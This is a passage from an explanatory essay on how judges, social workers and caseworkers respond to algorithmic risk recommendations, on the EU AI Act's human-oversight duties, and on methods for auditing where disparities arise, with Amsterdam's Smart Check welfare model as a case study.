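The Kentucky law also helps separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, because officers already had the risk levels before 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. A score of 13 means almost the same risk as a score of 14, but after the law only a score of 13 came with a recommendation against money bail. The gap in lenient decisions at that line widened from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points. Some judges may not have discussed the risk levels before the law required it. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in these borderline cases.

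Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simple version of the model, a judge sets money bail when

risk of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose money bail would keep half of defendants in jail, and the judge considers a visible mistake five times as bad as detaining someone. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 0.5/5 = 10 percent. If the judge can tell critics that the legislature recommended release, a mistake might seem only four times as bad, and the threshold would rise to 12.5 percent even though the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk hadn't changed.

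Judges still overrode the default in most cases. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that following every recommendation would have raised the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual rate rose only from 63 to 67 percent. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, likewise found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in release. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

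### Virginia, New York and the wider court evidence

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the people recommended for diversion, according to the American Constitution Society. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, summarises a study of these overrides by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice. For Black defendants, the departures tended to mean longer sentences. The tool's influence also faded over time, which suggests that judges were not growing dependent on it.

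Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They had to assume that people the judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges had spotted dangers that the score missed, the rise in reoffending would be larger than estimated.

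In a more recent case, New York City judges responded unequally to similar advice. The city's tool recommended release 88 percent of the time, at similar rates across racial groups (Shang, *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, 2025). Yet between 2021 and 2023, judges followed a recommendation of unconditional release in only about half of nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of violent ones (Davis Vanguard, *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, 2025). In one set of cases in the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*, judges followed the recommendation for 43 percent of white people, 32 percent of Hispanic people and an even smaller share of Black people. In the same cases, they set bail or ordered detention for 29 percent of white people, 39 percent of Hispanic people and 44 percent of Black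 people.

The Data Collaborative for Justice attributes part of this difference to double counting. The tool had already counted previous convictions and unstable housing against people and still recommended release, but judges then gave the same facts extra weight. Because these facts correlate with race, the extra weight fell more heavily on Black and Hispanic people, whether or not a judge was thinking about race.

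Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, though the decisions are less realistic. Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave some participants an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk and had a control group predict without it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, participants who saw the estimate predicted more accurately than the control group but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The estimate lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment in the review, participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

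The best-controlled court evidence comes from a field trial that randomly assigned whether the judge received a risk assessment in each of 1,891 cases. The judge followed the recommendations about 70 percent of the time, but the judge's errors in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without an assessment, overall or by race. The analysis published in 2023 covers only one judge, so it provides little evidence about how judges in general respond.

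Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges, and they see no sign of over-reliance. They also cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of a racial effect, though good studies were scarce. An average effect near zero could hide selective overriding like that in Kentucky, but it is a reason not to assume that every court with a risk tool has the same problem.

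### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) found much better results in a US child-protection agency. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. They had a few minutes for each family and could investigate about 30 percent of them.

Of 4,681 cases, the researchers randomly chose some in which the team could consult an algorithm. The algorithm gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years, based on past child-welfare records that the workers could already look up. Teams did not have to use it, but they did in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

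Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose cases were reviewed with the tool, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, and did not simply choose the cases with the highest scores.

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even at similar levels of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children, with no detectable rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, fewer than 200 cases across both arms of the trial, and fewer still had low scores, so a moderate increase in injuries could have gone undetected. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also halved, but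 none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard.

The injury result is more convincing because Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and measured injuries from hospital records, which do not depend on whether a social worker decided to investigate. It still calls for some caution, because a developer of the tool helps to lead the research programme that includes the trial. The result also comes from only one county and needs repeating elsewhere.

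### Why the social workers did better

The algorithm's score came from past records, while the social workers also had the new allegation, such as a teacher's account of a bruise. The participants in the résumé experiment had no extra information and, because the candidates were equally qualified, no good reason to depart from the advice.

Extra knowledge also let the teams make up for the algorithm's limited target. The algorithm predicted how likely foster care was, but an agency with few investigators should care about how much an investigation would help. Suppose an investigation would reduce one child's risk of serious harm from 40 to 39 percent and another's from 20 to 10 percent. A ranking by risk puts the first child higher, although an investigation would reduce the second child's risk by ten times as much. Grimon and Mills think the teams were weighing this benefit. The teams' notes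 suggest that the tool left them more time to discuss how a family's circumstances had changed, because they spent less effort searching for the family's history.

Judges have plenty of information that the algorithm lacks, but it helps only when they rely on the useful facts. In a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, some made better decisions than the algorithm and others made worse ones, though both groups used such information. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or in cases with aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave.

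Discussion may help people choose better. A social worker who wanted to investigate a low-scoring family had to persuade colleagues while someone wrote down the main points, whereas a Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with a few words to a pretrial officer. Grimon and Mills found that equity improved more when teams were larger. But they did not assign team size at random, so the difference could be due to busier days or different workers.

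Child-protection teams and judges face different limits on their choices. A child-protection team can't investigate every case, so each extra investigation takes time that another child might need. A judge can set money bail for every defendant and gets blamed only for releases that go wrong. Advice about who is most at risk seems more likely to improve decisions when decision-makers can act on only a fixed number of cases.

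Some of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. The child-protection trial measured children's injuries, while the Kentucky and New York override studies mainly compared judges' decisions with a tool's advice. An override is not necessarily a mistake, and an unequal override rate could reflect real differences between cases. Courts can't easily tell whether unequal rates reflect mistakes or real differences, because they know the outcomes only for people judges released. No experiment has varied private information, discussion and capacity separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

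### Explanations, training and slower decisions

Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that having a system explain its recommendation, which is often proposed as a way to help reviewers spot errors, can backfire. They asked 290 people in the UK to solve puzzles by judging whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and others got those recommendations along with explanations or alternative interpretations. Another group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

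The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory to separate skill from caution. In these measures, *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* is the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

- Skill: *d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)
- Caution: *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but every kind of recommendation made people less cautious. A plain recommendation lowered *c*, the measure of caution, by 0.19, and one with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. People who knew more about the task were more skilled, but their caution fell just as much.

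A shift of 0.34 in *c* can matter a great deal to someone under suspicion. Suppose a reviewer of face matches has *d*′ = 1 and *c* = 0.5, so she accepts 50 percent of true matches and 16 percent of false ones. If *c* falls to 0.16, she accepts 63 percent of true matches and 25 percent of false ones. With equal numbers of true and false matches, her accuracy rises from 67 to 69 percent, but her false accusations increase by more than half. Word puzzles are very different from police work, but the example shows why accuracy alone is a poor test of human review.

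The participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation stayed about as cautious as those with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation. An agency that reviews thousands of cases would have to pay for the extra time.

Explanations aimed at fairness have shown some promise. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole in simulated cases. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when given AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when deciding alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups, and adding the chart to the advice improved fairness only marginally, so most of the benefit may have come from people following balanced advice. The charts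 also showed randomly generated levels of bias, so the experiment did not test whether people can use an accurate warning to correct a biased system.

The evidence for bias training is weaker than the publicity about it suggests. Some participants in the résumé experiment first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious links, in this case between race and status. The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, announced that bias fell by 13 percent among people who began with the test, and suggested that companies might use such tests in training. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13 percent figure was significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

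### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law requires human review of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring and criminal justice. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an employer or a court, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary skills. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing.

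In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law is wrong to place the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on the provider alone. The provider controls what a reviewer sees on screen, but the deployer controls how many cases she must finish in an hour and whether her manager expects her to justify overriding the system. Conditions like these can also cause automation bias. Even a clear warning from the provider may not help if the deployer leaves reviewers no time to act on it.

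Enforcement will also be difficult. Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision requires showing what the reviewer should have decided without the advice, and often there is no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would help with the design of screens and training, but the research does not yet offer a reliable way to prevent automation bias. Comparing override rates between groups over thousands of decisions would be easier than proving bias in a single case, but a duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

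Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, so its warning covers people who copy the system's recommendations but not people who override them selectively. A successful warning could widen a disparity. Suppose it persuades the bank's loan officers to trust the system less, and they lift twice as many flags in each group, 60 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Refusals would fall to 16 percent in group A and 32 percent in group B. Both groups would get more loans, but the gap between their refusal rates would double from 8 to 16 percentage points.

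## Tracing a disparity to the stage that caused it

The invented bank's refusal rates of 28 and 36 percent could come from loan officers who lift flags unequally, or from a biased model whose advice everyone copies. The bank has to know which before it can repair anything. The most direct way to find out is to run the system again with one choice changed. Kleinberg and colleagues imply such a procedure in the questions they want plaintiffs to be able to ask, such as how large a hiring gap would have been if the firm had trained its model on another outcome in its records. For the bank, the steps would be:

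1. Rerun the stored data and code, and check that they reproduce the original gap.
2. Change one choice, such as the target.
3. Retrain the model, keeping every other choice the same.
4. Score the same applicants and measure the gap again.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult. A model that predicts any late payment gives higher scores than one that predicts a 90-day default, so a fixed threshold of 25 percent would flag many more people. The bank could instead hold the number of refusals fixed, as the tax study did with the number of audits. Training also involves chance, so an auditor should first retrain the original model several times. If the gap varies by 2 points between runs, a 1-point improvement after a change could be due to chance.

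### What an auditor needs

| Stage | Records to keep | What the auditor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Other outcomes for the same past cases | Which outcome the model predicts |
| Past cases | The training table, and the cases the team excluded | Which cases go in |
| Training | Code, settings and random starting points | Type of model, or how errors count |
| Inputs | Original forms, recordings or photographs | Which inputs the model gets, or how software reads them |
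| Threshold | Everyone's scores | Where the line falls |
| Human review | The recommendation, the final decision and what the reviewer saw | Nothing, unless people review cases again |

Outsiders rarely get all of this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that government agencies often buy their algorithms from companies that want to keep the details secret. They argue that the law should require firms to store the components and hand them over in a dispute. Their precedent for costly record-keeping is the Dodd-Frank Act, which made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

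An auditor with less access can still compare a firm's inputs with those of its competitors, and its training cases with all its past applicants, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. They also suggest feeding the training program invented data in which Black applicants are more productive on average than white applicants. If the resulting model still favours white applicants, the training procedure is probably at fault.

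A replay can show whom a changed system would select but, because of selective labels, often not whether those decisions would be right.

Human review is the hardest stage to replay. A log can record every override but not the reason for it, and even a cooperative manager can't reliably say how she would have decided if an applicant had been of another race. Statistics may not help either. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that has hired 10 people for a job in five years, with 20 qualifications that could plausibly matter, so almost no two people are similar enough to compare.

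The bank could randomly vary what its loan officers see in new cases, as the child-protection trial did. This is better than showing them old cases again, which they might remember or handle differently in a test. The bank also can't assume that officers would respond to a new model's flags as they did to the old model's. In Kentucky, judges' decisions changed when the law attached a recommendation to the same risk scores.

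### How the order of changes affects the credit

Suppose the gap in refusal rates is 20 percentage points. It falls to 12 if the bank changes only the target, to 14 if it changes only the threshold, and to 10 if it changes both.

| Order | Credit to the target | Credit to the threshold | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 10 |
| Threshold first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 | 10 |
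| Average | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The credit each change gets depends on which is made first, because some people would be helped by either one. Take 100 applicants from group B, and assume that neither change affects group A or causes any new refusals. The new target alone prevents 8 refusals, the new threshold alone prevents 6, and both together prevent 10. So 8 + 6 − 10 = 4 applicants would be accepted under either change alone, and whichever change is made first gets the credit for them. Averaging over the two orders gives each change credit for two of the four.

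The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each stage's effect over every possible order of changes. It treats the stages evenly but takes a lot of computing, because the auditor has to test every combination of changes. Three choices with two options each make eight combinations, and ten such choices make 1,024.

The average is also not always the number a bank needs. A bank that can make only one change should compare the 8 points it would gain from a new target with the 6 it would gain from a new threshold. If it has already changed its target, a new threshold will gain it 2 points, not the average of 4.

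Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If neighbourhood and high school carry nearly the same information about race, a model that loses one can rely on the other. When the bank removes either input alone, the gap might stay at 20 points, and the bank would wrongly conclude that neither input contributes to it. Removing both might reduce the gap to 12 points.

The remaining 10 points in the first example are unexplained and may still reflect discrimination. They could come from wrong labels, from loan officers' decisions or from a real difference in how often the groups default. A different replacement target might also have removed more of the gap.

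Kleinberg and colleagues offer a formula that divides up the whole gap in average scores between two groups. Let *D* stand for a gap in averages, *f* for people's true productivity, *g* for the outcome the firm chose, *h* for the best prediction of *g* from the available inputs, and *t* for the trained model's score. Then

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(*t*) − *D*(*h*)]

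If the four gaps are 4 points in true productivity, 10 in the chosen outcome, 13 in the best prediction and 12 in the actual scores, the formula gives 4 + 6 + 3 − 1 = 12. This attributes 4 points to structural disadvantage outside the system, 6 to the choice of outcome, 3 to the inputs and −1 to the training.

The parts always add up to the total gap because each intermediate gap is added once and subtracted once. But the formula takes the choices in one fixed order, and another order could divide the same 12 points differently. An auditor would also need to know people's true productivity, which nobody observes. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which choices to examine than for assigning blame.

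### Small gaps that compound

Testing each stage separately can also miss a disparity that builds up across several. Suppose an employer uses three screens in a row, and each passes 50 percent of the remaining applicants from group A but only 45 percent of those from group B.

| Applicants still in after | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Recorded interview | 25% | 20.3% | 0.81 |
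| Final interview | 12.5% | 9.1% | 0.73 |

If group B passes each of an employer's three screens at 90 percent of group A's rate, every screen meets the four-fifths rule of thumb. But group B's pass rate over the whole process could be only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 of group A's, which is below the 0.80 threshold. If all three screens test the same skill, the people who pass the first may do equally well in the others, and the ratio would stay at 0.90. The employer therefore has to measure the whole process as well as each screen.

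Computer scientists have studied this problem in general terms. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a decision fair if people who are similar for its purpose have similar chances. If *p* is a person's chance of a good outcome and *d*(*u*, *v*) measures how much persons *u* and *v* differ in relevant ways, a fair system satisfies

|*p*<sub>u</sub> − *p*<sub>v</sub>| ≤ *d*(*u*, *v*)

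Systems that each meet this condition may fail it when they are combined. Suppose a website has room for one advertisement. An employer bids to show a job advertisement to half of all qualified people, men and women alike. A grocery service bids for 60 percent of women and 20 percent of men, because women buy from it more often, and it always outbids the employer. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is then

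- (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 20 percent for a qualified woman
- (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40 percent for a qualified man

An auditor who examined only the employer's bids would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with almost any two competing tasks, whatever rule decides who wins when both bid. They also cite research on real advertising campaigns that were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups.

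One remedy is for the website to pick one of the two advertisers at random before either bids. With equal odds, 25 percent of qualified men and 25 percent of qualified women would see the job advertisement. But the share of qualified women who see any advertisement would fall from 80 to 55 percent, so the website would lose money.

Decisions that are each unfair can also combine into a fair outcome. Suppose one college admits 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and an equally good college does the reverse. If the colleges decide independently, a student from either group who applies to both has a 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76 percent chance of at least one offer. Now suppose students need financial aid, and the first college gives it to everyone it admits but the second gives it to only half. The chance of an offer that a student can afford to accept is 68 percent in group A and 58 percent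 in group B.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't safely establish whether a system is fair. Their proof shows that fair parts can form an unfair system, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. An auditor still has to decide which final outcome matters, such as getting an offer or being able to attend.

### Discrimination already in the file

Replaying the bank's system can't detect discrimination that happened before an applicant's file arrived. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) offers a way to measure it. The paper defines direct discrimination as a decision-maker treating people with identical files differently, and systemic discrimination as the part of a disparity that arises because discrimination in other decisions changed the files. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

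They illustrate this with an imaginary clinic, where a nurse writes down each patient's family history and a physician uses the notes to decide whether to recommend cancer screening. Three economists study the physician's recommendations, and each gets a different answer.

| What the economist holds equal | Who gets fewer recommendations |
|---|---|
| The nurse's notes | White patients, somewhat |
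| What patients tell the nurse | Black patients, slightly |
| Whether patients have cancer | Black patients, by a lot |

The nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious language, and the physician only partly corrects for this. Black patients are also less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer. All three economists are right, because each starts measuring at a different point. An auditor of the bank must likewise choose whether to compare people with equal scores, equal applications or equal ability to repay.

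Fixing one stage can also cause trouble at another. If someone corrected the clinic nurse's notes but the physician kept adjusting for the old bias, white patients would get too few recommendations.

In an experiment, Bohren and colleagues had a language model write recommendation letters for pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was a man's or a woman's. They then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates for technical jobs. The candidates were men with letters written for men, women with those same letters except for the name and pronouns, or women with letters written for women.

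Changing only the name and pronouns made no significant difference to the managers' ratings. But managers rated women with letters written for women 0.29 standard deviations lower on likelihood of hiring than men with letters written for men, and almost all of that gap came from the letters. An audit that changed only names would have found no significant bias among the managers and missed the effect of the letters.

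The experiment doesn't measure how human referees write, although earlier studies found similar differences in real letters. It also never paired men with letters written for women, so it divides the gap in only one order.

In a second experiment, Bohren and colleagues traced discrimination from one job to the next. They sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms that earlier research had found to discriminate heavily, and counted how many applicants got a call.

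| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

Employers who hire only experienced people can put Black applicants at a disadvantage, even if they appear to discriminate little, because Black applicants find it harder to get the first job that gives them experience. In places with a typical number of openings, Bohren and colleagues attribute about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring to this earlier disadvantage. The share is smaller where jobs are very scarce or very plentiful.

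A simplified calculation shows that the order matters here too. Suppose everyone applies for eight first jobs, the typical number of local openings, and then for one second job. Hiring managers told the researchers that about 55 percent of calls to inexperienced applicants and 71 percent of calls to experienced ones lead to an offer. On these figures, 70 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants would gain experience, and 19.7 percent and 12.7 percent, respectively, would get the second job.

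Giving Black applicants the same experience as white applicants would close 3 points of that 7-point gap. If second-round employers first stopped discriminating directly, equal experience would close only 2 more points. The systemic share of the gap is therefore 43 percent if experience is equalized first and 28 percent if direct discrimination ends first. The order matters because experience is worth more to Black applicants while employers discriminate mainly against those without it. Bohren and colleagues discuss this problem in their theory, and one of their measures averages the results from the two orders.

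US law sometimes covers systemic discrimination through the doctrine of disparate impact. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for transfers. The company treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike. But discrimination in education had left fewer Black workers with diplomas, and workers didn't need one to do the jobs.

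### Audits without data on race

All these comparisons require knowing each person's group. US lenders generally may not collect data on applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often infer it from names and addresses, as the tax researchers did. Regulators used this method in a series of car-loan cases starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such guesses could support heavy penalties. Insurance rules in New York and draft rules in Colorado also allow for the use of inferred race.

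Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show what happens when an auditor assigns each person one inferred race and treats it as the truth. Suppose a lender refuses 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white applicants. Of the people the auditor labels Black, 70 percent are Black and the rest are white. Of those labelled white, 90 percent are white and the rest are Black. The auditor would measure refusal rates of

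- 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 15 = 25.5 percent for people labelled Black
- 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 16.5 percent for people labelled white

The measured gap is the true gap times (*a* + *b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the shares of correct labels in the two groups. Here that factor is 0.6, so a true gap of 15 points appears to be 9.

This formula assumes that the lender treats mislabelled people like the rest of their true group, but it may not. White people whom the auditor labels Black often live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where refusals may be more common for everyone. If the lender refused 40 percent of these white people and only 15 percent of the Black people labelled white, the measured gap would be 18 points.

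Xin and colleagues tested the method on North Carolina voters who had reported their race, matched with average car insurance prices in their postal areas. Labelling errors varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions, and they remained correlated with prices after the usual statistical controls. The errors could make a disparity look smaller or larger, as earlier studies of mortgages had also found.

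The same errors could mislead an auditor who replays a system. Since inferred race depends partly on address, removing neighbourhood from a model's inputs may shrink the measured gap more than the true one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an auditor could check by asking a sample of applicants to report their race.

### Where people look for the cause

Auditors can't replay every choice, so they have to guess where to start. In the classroom exercise by Black and colleagues, even trained students struggled to connect a harm with a plausible cause. The child-welfare team thought a tool might disadvantage Black families because it recorded race only as White, Black or Other, but couldn't have explained how that would raise Black families' scores. The finance team blamed lending disparities on developers' biases, without naming a choice that an auditor could change and test.

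Some students hadn't clearly defined what their system predicted. On the organ-transplant team, some said it decided who should receive an organ, and others said it predicted who would. An auditor who confused these two targets could not retrace the choice between them.

Research offers the most help with statistical modelling, because the fairness papers that Black and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with that stage. They found few studies of how stages interact and no tools for predicting how a team's handling of missing data would affect fairness, even though discarding incomplete records can change a model's disparities considerably.

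Newer evidence shows a similar focus on the later stages. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, which provide ready-made code for measuring and reducing bias. The projects most often tried to reduce bias during training, typically by adding a fairness constraint. Users who posted questions about the libraries struggled to decide what fairness meant in their case, which method to choose and how to check that it had worked.

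*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that most attention went to adjusting a model's results after training, and less to early stages and the root causes of bias. So researchers and programmers favour different remedies, but both mostly intervene after someone has chosen the target and gathered the records.

These counts probably miss some early repairs. Many of the public projects were for learning, and companies keep most of their code private. A fairness library also can't give a bank a better target, so a team that fixed its disparity by changing its target might never appear in a survey of library use.

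## Whether repairing the stages is enough

The city of Amsterdam tried to repair nearly every stage of a decision system before relying on it. When a resident applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

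The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draws on interviews and versions of the model that the city disclosed. The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Staff got training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

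### The correction and the pilot

In 2022 the city tested the original model on about a year of recent applications and found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the audit behind the article, gives these results.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
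| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the number of wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group. Meeting this requirement can still leave applicants with nothing to investigate more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The table implies that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, according to the labels. If the model wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would show no gap. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model would still flag 35 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch.

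To correct the model, the team gave some training records more weight than others. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones as worth investigating. Multiplying the 60 by 50/60 and the other 40 by 50/40 gives the non-Western group a weighted total of 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled. Multiplying the Western group's 40 by 50/40 and its other 60 by 50/60 gives the same split, so nationality and the label are no longer correlated in the weighted records. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished on the earlier applications, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

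The city then ran a live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project that November. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

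Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's own project history, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The journalists also disagree about whether caseworkers and the model screened the same applications in parallel. If they didn't, the city had no direct comparison, and neither conclusion about the model's performance is very well supported.

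### Which stages failed

| What went wrong | Stage |
|---|---|
| "Worth investigating" was partly a subjective judgement | Target and labels |
| The records covered only people already under investigation | Past cases |
| Correcting for nationality widened the gap for parents | Training |
| The model flagged too many people | Threshold |
| The gaps changed direction in the pilot | Unclear |
| Benefit recipients opposed the whole project | None of the stages so far |

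The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, the opposite of the model's errors in the first test. The selection of past cases may explain this difference. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each group include 60 with real problems, and caseworkers find all of them but also investigate 60 innocent Dutch applicants and 40 innocent non-Dutch ones. Problems then appear in 50 percent of the Dutch records and 60 percent of the non-Dutch records, although both groups have the same number of real problems. A model trained on these records could learn to flag non-Dutch applicants more often because caseworkers had investigated more innocent Dutch ones. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of errors, and the city would need labels for a random sample of applications to check it.

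The threshold is easier to diagnose. More than half of the training cases carried the label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If the score was accurate for training data in which half the cases deserved investigation, and only 7 percent of real applications do, the odds need adjusting:

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

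These odds correspond to a risk of about 9 percent, not 56. The calculation assumes that deserving cases otherwise look the same in both sets of data, and that undeserving cases do too. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Part of the reversal may have been luck. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22 percent higher, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The real counts may give a clearer answer, but even if the model was fair, the city could hardly have proved it with so few cases.

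The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives that advised the city, objected to the project itself, so a better threshold would not have satisfied it. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everybody's data this way was therefore disproportionate. The team responded by dropping age and some other inputs, which did not address that objection. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

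### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suggests that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, meaning that it applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what colour a number is. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of officials, rules, software and appeals that decides what happens to a person. Equal error rates are a property of a score, so they cannot show whether that arrangement is fair.

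He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Someone could object to that on behalf of defendants of every race, and comparing groups would not reveal the grounds for the objection.

A bias audit does not establish that a tool works. Companies that sell hiring software often advertise that it has passed such audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether it predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview product found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass many audits, since it would reject about half of every group, but applicants would still have wasted their time on the interviews.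 Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs, so this burden falls mostly on poorer people. An audit of one employer's applicants would not show that.

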